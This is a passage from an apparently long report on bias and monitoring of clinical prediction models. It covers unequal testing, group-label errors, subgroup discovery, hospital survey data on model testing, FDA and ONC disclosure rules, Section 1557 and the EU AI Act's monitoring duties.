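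Unequal testing makes a model worse for one group only under some conditions. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) studied these conditions in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, using proofs and simulated patients. If two groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, a model ranks patients equally well in both, however unequal the testing, because it cannot distinguish the groups. In simulations where one group had a higher risk, under-testing that group widened the AUC gap between the groups, but under-testing the lower-risk group left a gap of at most 0.01.

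The groups may also differ in how symptoms relate to disease, as men and women do with heart attacks. Under-testing can then create a gap unless doctors test patients strictly in order of risk within each group.

AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If a hospital misses a random half of a group's cases, a model trained on its records may score that group about half as high as it should, with no drop in AUC.

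In records of about 418,000 admissions to a Boston hospital, Chang and colleagues found that Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to get six common kinds of test, including blood cultures and chest X-rays. They did not adjust for how ill the patients were. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* adjusted for illness in emergency visits at the same hospital and one in Michigan by matching Black and white patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency.

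After matching, the gap between White and Black patients in how often they got blood counts at the Boston hospital shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. White patients got a blood culture, which can reveal a serious infection, in 10.3% of matched visits, compared with 9.5% for Black patients. Black patients got a troponin test, which checks for heart damage, more often than White patients (19.3% compared with 17.2%). The Michigan results were similar.

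If doctors found infections in proportion to the cultures they took, the recorded infection rate for Black patients would be about 8% too low relative to the rate for white patients, a far milder distortion than in the example above. But the matched comparison covers only people who reached an emergency department, and about half of Black patients' visits in Boston had no match. It also cannot show whether one group got too few tests or the other got too many.

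#### Testing the untested

The hospital can find out directly by testing some of the patients whom doctors did not test. Suppose group B has 600 untested patients, including the 50 hidden cases. The hospital offers a test to 120 of them, chosen at random, and finds 10 cases. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 50 hidden cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 88. If the model flagged none of the hidden cases, its true sensitivity is probably between 29% and 51%, so even this small sample is enough to rule out the 80% in the log.

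An estimate from random testing depends on who accepts the test. It will still be too low if the people with the worst access to care decline most often. Random testing is also hard to justify when the test is risky or painful, as a biopsy is.

In a chart review, clinicians read the full notes of a sample of patients and judge who was ill. They can find a diagnosis that a doctor wrote down without ordering a laboratory test, but not an illness that nobody noticed. Missed illnesses are more likely among people who see doctors less, because their notes are sparse. Chang and colleagues note that reviewing charts can cost too much for large databases, so developers use test results instead.

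Statistical methods can help somewhat. Threshold tests estimate how high a patient's risk had to be before doctors ordered a test, so they can show when one group had to be sicker than another to get tested. Positive-unlabeled learning treats untested patients as unknown instead of healthy. Chang and colleagues consider it promising, but say there has been little research on versions for groups with different testing rates.

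### Missing, wrong and coarse group labels

Monitoring by group requires knowing each person's group, and people whose group isn't recorded often differ from the rest. In the suicide study described earlier, an audit that dropped patients with no recorded race would have left out some of the people at greatest risk.

Some organizations that lack data on race infer it. A common method in the United States combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of their neighborhood. Errors in the inferred race usually make the differences between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% for group A and 60% for group B. If 30% of the cases that the method assigns to B actually belong to A, and 5% of those it assigns to A belong to B, the audit will measure sensitivities of 79% for A and 66% for B, a gap of 13 points instead of 20.

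Inferring group membership can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the method identifies members of group B only in segregated neighborhoods, where the model catches 50% of their cases, and misses those who live elsewhere, where it catches 70%. The audit will then report 50% for the whole group. An auditor can't tell which error has occurred without checking a sample of the inferred groups against the groups people say they belong to.

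*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can infer a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Deleting race from the inputs therefore may not prevent a model from using it. Using inferred race for an audit would be risky, because patients whose race is inferred incorrectly may also have unusual vital signs, which could affect the predictions being audited.

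Even recorded categories differ between hospitals. The Boston hospital in the matched study recorded "Hispanic/Latino" as a race, so researchers could not identify Black or white Hispanic patients there. The Michigan hospital did not record it as a race, so the "white" group was defined differently at the two hospitals.

Broad categories can hide differences, as "Asian" did in the tests of PREVENT. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) cites an analysis of 60 papers on algorithmic fairness that found 14 schemes for classifying race, none of which matched the US census. It also cites evidence that a small change in definitions can double the measured disparity.

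Researchers also tend to compare groups by the same few traits. Of the 73 studies of fairness in health care AI that Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed, 90% grouped people by demographic traits such as sex, race or age. Only 19% used socioeconomic traits, 14% used clinical traits, and 5% used features of the institution, such as the type of scanner. Caste in South Asia, or language and rural residence in Africa, may matter more than the categories protected by American law.

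#### Groups within groups

Checking one trait at a time can miss a problem that affects people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in young women, 50% in older women and 70% in men of any age. If young and older women have equal numbers of cases, sensitivity is 70% for both sexes, so comparing men with women would not reveal the lower sensitivity in older women.

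Carruthers, Straw and colleagues (2022), in *Representational ethical model calibration*, looked for such combinations in UK Biobank. They predicted long-term blood sugar and found larger errors for men, smokers and people in deprived areas. They then used software to sort the volunteers into 50 groups by overall similarity. Error varied more between these groups than between men and women or between smokers and non-smokers. Training on extra copies of the worst-served groups' records reduced those groups' error but raised everyone else's by about three times as much.

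Checking every combination in advance quickly becomes impractical. Five ethnic groups, two sexes, three age bands and three kinds of insurance make 90 groups. The earlier example needed 36 cases to detect a large fall in sensitivity. Collecting that many in each group would take at least 3,240 cases, and far more if some groups are rare.

#### Letting software find the groups

In subgroup discovery, software sorts patients by patterns in the data, and researchers measure the model's errors in each resulting group before working out who is in it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, October 2026) evaluates this method in detail, using 223,228 chest X-rays and a model for detecting an enlarged heart.

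The researchers first used a general-purpose image model to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. Clustering software then grouped images with similar descriptions and similar predictions from the heart model. The software didn't need patients' traits or diagnoses, but the researchers needed diagnoses to measure the heart model's errors. They measured those errors on a different set of images from the one used to form the groups.

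| | 15 discovered groups | Groups from recorded traits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The method itself produces some of the spread in the wider ranges. Because the software used the heart model's predictions to form the groups, it tended to put high-scoring images together. In one group, the model flagged almost every image, so it found 98% of the enlarged hearts but also wrongly flagged 98% of the other images. Enlarged hearts were also far more common in some groups than in others, which affects accuracy. Only the group with the 98% rates had an AUC significantly different from the rest.

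Still, the method found problems that recorded traits had not revealed. Most of the groups reflected how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side, or whether it showed a medical device. In a group with many overweight men, the model detected about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. In a group associated with medical devices and with needing an interpreter, it detected 37%. Neither figure proves that weight or language caused the misses.

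Another group of images on which the model did poorly included many that showed pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that group raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%, though only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers. In a separate check, the researchers added artificial marks to X-rays, and the software correctly separated the X-rays by their combination of marks without being told about the marks.

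Some groups remained unexplained. Two of them had similar recorded traits, but the model's sensitivity differed by 24 points between them. Bissoto and colleagues suggest having a specialist examine such images and, in the meantime, sending similar patients for human review. That seems sensible for safety, but a hospital cannot easily tell whether an unexplained group consists of people it has a duty to serve better or images from a faulty machine.

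### People and harms outside the records

Sorting records differently cannot reveal people who are missing from them. Suppose a group makes up 12% of the adults near a hospital but about 4% of the patients whom a model scores. If the group falls ill as often as everyone else, the model scores only about a third of its cases. A model with 80% sensitivity among the patients it scores would then find about 27% of the group's cases.

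Comparing the hospital's patients with a census can reveal such an absence, but not the reason for it. Members of the group may be younger, go to another hospital, or be unable to afford a visit. Disease registers, surveys and death records help distinguish between these explanations. If people in the group often die of heart disease without any earlier visit to a clinic, good health is unlikely to explain their absence. These sources have gaps too. For example, officials may record some suicides as accidents.

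Losing patients can make a model appear to perform better. Suppose a model catches 90% of 60 cases in one group and 50% of 40 cases in another, for an overall sensitivity of 74%. If half of the worse-served group stops coming, overall sensitivity rises to 80%, although the model has not improved for anyone. Feng and colleagues note that a model's use or performance may lead patients to leave a hospital system, and they list this among the sources of bias in monitoring. A hospital can watch for such departures by tracking missed appointments, people who leave before a doctor sees them, and patients who do not return.

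Monitoring software would not detect some other harms. A patient may feel that a doctor dismissed their symptoms because of a score, or may tell the next doctor less. Hospitals can learn of these harms by asking patients, including those who have left. Patients often do not know that a model was involved, so a useful survey would ask about events, such as a refused referral, and staff would then check whether a score played a part.

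Complaints reveal some failures. Mahamadou and colleagues cite interviews from 2019 in which developers said they often discovered unfairness only after release. One engineer expected to hear about it "if someone raises hell online". Relying on complaints favors people who have the time, language and confidence to complain. Complaints also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and said nothing. They are better for deciding what to investigate. Official incident databases, which the next section covers, cannot give an error rate for the same reason.

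Community review asks people about likely harms before or during a tool's use. At Stanford Health Care, Mahamadou and colleagues held individual interviews and two patient focus groups about three tools: one to reduce unnecessary blood tests, one to find a rare heart condition and one to predict readmission. They asked patients, clinicians and developers who might be more likely to be harmed. Participants identified 11 groups at risk, mostly defined by social circumstances or illness rather than the traits that most fairness studies examine.

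A hospital can use these answers to decide where to look, but someone still has to measure whether the tools fail those groups. The patients also came from the hospital's own partnership program, so they already had a connection with the hospital. To hear from people who avoid the hospital or cannot reach it, staff would have to recruit elsewhere, such as through shelters, free clinics and community organizations.

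## How often anyone checks, and what the law requires

The checks described in the last two sections take staff time, good records and many cases. The main evidence on how often US hospitals do even a simple version of them comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Hospitals report whether they use predictive models and what share of those models have been tested on local patients.

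### What hospitals report

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers from 2023 and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to Healthcare Dive. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

A federal data brief, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), reported the next year's answers. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Among hospitals that used them, the share that had tested all or most of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year, and the share that had tested all or most for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%. In response to a new question, 58% said they evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch.

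Including hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models raises the figures to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for checks after launch. News reports on the 2023 survey, such as *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025), said that fewer than half of hospitals using the tools had evaluated them for bias. That seems to be true only if the count includes only hospitals that tested most of their models, since 73% had tested at least a few. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review, probably makes the same mistake when it reports that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after launch.

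In 2024, 21% of hospitals using predictive models answered "don't know" when asked about testing for bias, 18% when asked about checks after launch, and 15% when asked about testing for accuracy. If these answers count toward the same total, as they appear to, only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said they had not done a given kind of testing. The person answering is usually the chief information officer, so "don't know" may mean that someone else in the hospital keeps the results, or that there are none.

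Hospitals also tend to do all of these checks or none. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that in 2024 about 47% of hospitals using models applied all three kinds of check to most or all of their models, and 33% applied none that widely.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports on the newest survey, from 2025, but gives no results on testing. It found that 69% of hospitals used predictive models and 53% used AI for scheduling, which can include predicting missed appointments. The 69% does not show a decline from 71%, because the question had changed to include models outside the medical-record system.

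### Which hospitals lag

The 2024 answers differ widely by type of hospital. The last three columns of the table give percentages of the hospitals that use predictive models.

| | Use predictive models | Tested all or most for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Checked all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
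| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Independent hospitals are falling further behind hospitals in a system on testing models for bias. In 2023, 30% of independent hospitals that used models had tested all or most of them for bias, compared with 46% of hospitals in a system. By 2024 the gap had grown from 16 points to 31, because the share rose among hospitals in a system but not among independent ones. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 survey used models, so each figure for them has a margin of error of about 7 points, but the gap is far larger than that. The high figures for for-profit hospitals may come from a few large chains that gave the same answers for every hospital they own.

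Critical access hospitals are small, remote hospitals with about 25 beds or fewer. Even with more money, they would have too few patients to check on their own how well a model works for small groups. Suppose one treats 40 patients with sepsis a year, four of whom belong to a minority group. It would need nine years to collect the 36 cases required in the earlier monitoring example. Hospitals of this size would have to pool their results with others or rely on the developer's tests.

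In the 2025 survey, hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely to use predictive models than otherwise similar hospitals, and critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that in 2023, hospitals that built their own models tested them more often than hospitals that used a model from their health record vendor. Building a model takes specialists who also know how to test it, and only 23% of independent hospitals with predictive models had built any, compared with 55% of hospitals in a system.

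### What "tested for bias" can mean

All of these figures come from hospitals' own answers, which nobody verified. About half of the hospitals that received the 2024 survey replied. The researchers weighted the replies to match all US hospitals in size, ownership and region, but weighting cannot correct the bias if hospitals with better habits were more willing to answer.

A hospital could also truthfully say that it had tested for bias if it had once compared patients with diabetes to patients with heart failure, because the survey question's example is "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors". The survey has no questions about which groups the hospital compared, how many cases it had, what it found or whether it then changed anything.

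The number of false positives is also a poor guide to how many people miss out on a benefit. In the made-up clinic at the start, group B had fewer false positives than group A, but the model missed 60% of the sick people in group B.

The question about checks after launch does not separate a single review from continuous monitoring, and it does not mention groups. There is therefore no national figure for how many hospitals repeatedly measure a live model's errors for each group, which is the practice that matters most here. The share must be well below 79%.

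### Device files

A hospital that cannot test a model itself may look for the developer's results. If the model counts as a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence when it authorizes the product. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) read the summaries for 692 AI devices authorized up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries (about 25) gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and fewer than 1% gave any information about income or social circumstances. Lin and colleagues (2025) read nearly the same set of summaries and found no demographic information in 95.5% of them.

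Muralidharan and colleagues also found that 9.0% of the files contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues, who argue for statistical monitoring, cite the same figure as the share of tools with a plan for such surveillance.

A manufacturer may have given the FDA results by race, or a monitoring plan, that it left out of the public summary. But a hospital can read only the summary, and about 96% of these summaries don't show whether the tests included patients like its own. The reviews also cover devices authorized before the FDA's more recent guidance, so newer summaries may be better.

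### Why incident reports rarely show harm to a group

The FDA also runs MAUDE, a public database of incidents involving medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and doctors and patients may send reports too. Lin and colleagues found 489 reported events, which involved 36 of the 691 AI devices in their review. Of these events, 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death.

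The small number of reports does not show that devices without reports are safe for every group. Someone has to notice an incident before reporting it, and a missed case often looks like bad luck. If a model gives a sick patient a low score, no alert appears, and the doctor who finds the disease months later may not know that a model was involved. The software has not malfunctioned either, since it calculated the score as its developer intended.

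Even a careful reader of the database would struggle to see that a device misses cases more often in one group than in another. Suppose a device misses 20% of 900 cases in group A and 40% of 100 cases in group B, or 180 cases in A and 40 in B. If staff report one missed case in 50, the database will contain about four reports from group A and one from group B. The reader could not tell from those five reports that the device is twice as likely to miss a case in group B. That would require knowing each patient's group and how many people in each group had the disease, and the database does not contain those totals.

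Mandatory reporting does not cover models that are not medical devices. In August 2026, the patient-safety organization ECRI began accepting voluntary reports of AI errors through its existing network (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports could cover tools that MAUDE leaves out, but, like MAUDE reports, they cannot be used to calculate error rates.

A complete log of decisions is much more informative. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on federal policy, describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Anyone can calculate this rate because the government counted every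 request, but the public has the records only because a campaign group sued for them.

### The end of required disclosure

Until now, hospitals could also learn about the models in their record systems through disclosures that federal rules required. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies medical-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool with certified software has had to give users 31 facts about it. These include who paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, its known risks, and how well its training data represent different demographic groups. They also include how the developer validated the tool, tested it for fairness, and would monitor it. Developers also had to assess and manage the tool's risks.

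ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, removes both the disclosures and the risk-management requirement. ONC published it on October 28, 2026. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on December 28, except for a few amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027. The change to decision support takes effect on the December date.

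The original proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule removes 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC abandoned more than half of the planned removals but kept this change.

ONC's main reason for the change is that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, often called model cards, while caring for patients. It also argues that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. When it proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the expected savings from the whole rule, not just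 from the model card change. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the adjustments but did not mention the model cards by name.

A large majority of the public comments on this part of the rule opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the committees that buy and oversee a hospital's software, rather than for individual doctors. A committee could use a card to decide whether to switch on a tool, and later to compare the tool's results with what the developer had promised. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as the commentary advises.

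This objection seems stronger than ONC's main reason, because few clinicians would have time to read about training data at the bedside anyway. Contracts are also a weak substitute at the hospitals that most need the information. Among hospitals that use predictive models, 90% of critical access hospitals and 82% of independent hospitals have at least one model from their record vendor. These hospitals test less than others, and a hospital with 25 beds has little power to demand extra documents from a national software company.

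Still, nobody has shown that the cards protected patients. The requirement will have lasted less than two years, and it never covered tools that hospitals built themselves or bought separately from other companies. Developers could also mark some items as unavailable, including results from outside validation. Testing for bias rose between 2023 and 2024, before the requirement began, so the rise is not evidence that disclosure works, although some hospitals may have been preparing for the requirement. The published results of the 2025 survey do not cover testing, so they cannot show whether it rose further once the cards arrived.

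### What the civil rights rule asks of hospitals

ONC's argument depends largely on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers any tool staff use in making clinical decisions, from a neural network to a paper flowchart. Since May 2025, hospitals must make continuing reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

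In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A June 2026 Federal Register notice lists the affected provisions. The section on decision support tools is not among them, and the notice states that the rest of the rule remains in force. ONC still relied on the rule in October 2026, when it gave its reasons for HTI-5.

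The duties are broad but vague. A hospital has to consider nearly every clinical model, because nearly all of them use age. But the rule does not require it to measure errors by group, repeat any measurement or publish the results. Whether a hospital's effort is reasonable depends partly on its size and resources, and on what the developer has told it about the risk of discrimination. After HTI-5, developers may tell a hospital less unless it asks.

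Looking at a model's inputs can also point a hospital toward the wrong problem. The care-management algorithm that used costs as its label took age as an input but not race. A hospital would have had a reason to examine it, but nothing would have prompted staff to compare Black and white patients. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination would still have applied. That ban also covers scheduling software, but the specific duties do not, because the software does not support clinical decisions. A clinic that overbooks patients based on their predicted risk of missing appointments therefore need not make these checks.

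Enforcement depends largely on complaints, and patients are unlikely to complain if they do not know that a model scored them. A patient who received no referral would have to suspect that a model was involved, and would then need figures on other patients to show that the model treated the patient's own group worse.

### Device guidance

ONC also argues that the FDA oversees the safety of algorithms, but the FDA does so only for software that the law treats as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that supports a health professional's decision, if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Many predictive tools inside record systems have never gone through FDA review. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance on the exemption and widened the range of decision-support software it does not intend to regulate.

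The exemption does give developers some reason to be open about their software. To qualify, they must enable a professional to understand a recommendation without relying mainly on the software, and the FDA recommends that they describe the data and validation behind it. These expectations are much less specific than a list of 31 facts, and developers largely decide for themselves whether they qualify.

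The FDA has asked more of AI medical devices in recent years. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe the demographic makeup of their data, report performance by subgroup and explain how they will monitor the product after release. Separate guidance, finalized in December 2024, lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified changes, such as retraining, if it sets out how it will test each new version and what result would stop the change. A manufacturer could use such a plan to add records from an under-represented group without applying again each time, which removes one practical obstacle to repairing a model.

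FDA guidance describes what the agency would like to see but does not bind manufacturers. They still have good reason to follow it before authorization, because the FDA can refuse to authorize a device if the evidence is too weak, but they have much less reason afterward.

### Monitoring duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. In health care, these include systems that triage emergency patients, systems that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health services, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers must train and test these systems on data that adequately represent the intended patients, and must check for biases that could lead to discrimination.

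After release, the developer must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The hospital must monitor how the system operates, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell the developer about risks. Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. For medical devices, which already have their own system for reporting injuries, the Act requires separate reports only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, including laws against discrimination.

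The Act sets no limit on the gap between groups and no minimum number of cases a developer must collect before declaring a group well served. Developers must show that the system continues to meet the Act's requirements, including those on bias, and for many systems that seems hard to do without results by group. A lenient regulator might still accept a plan that tracked only overall accuracy.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, had postponed them. Duties for uses the Act lists by name, such as emergency triage, now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028, a year late. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act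 where most of these duties would not apply to them directly. The EU's older device law already requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale, but it does not specifically require them to compare performance across groups.

Models already on the market when the duties begin will mostly stay exempt until their developers significantly change the design. A developer could therefore keep selling an old model that fails a small group, while a competitor that redesigns its model to serve the group better would have to meet the full requirements. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.
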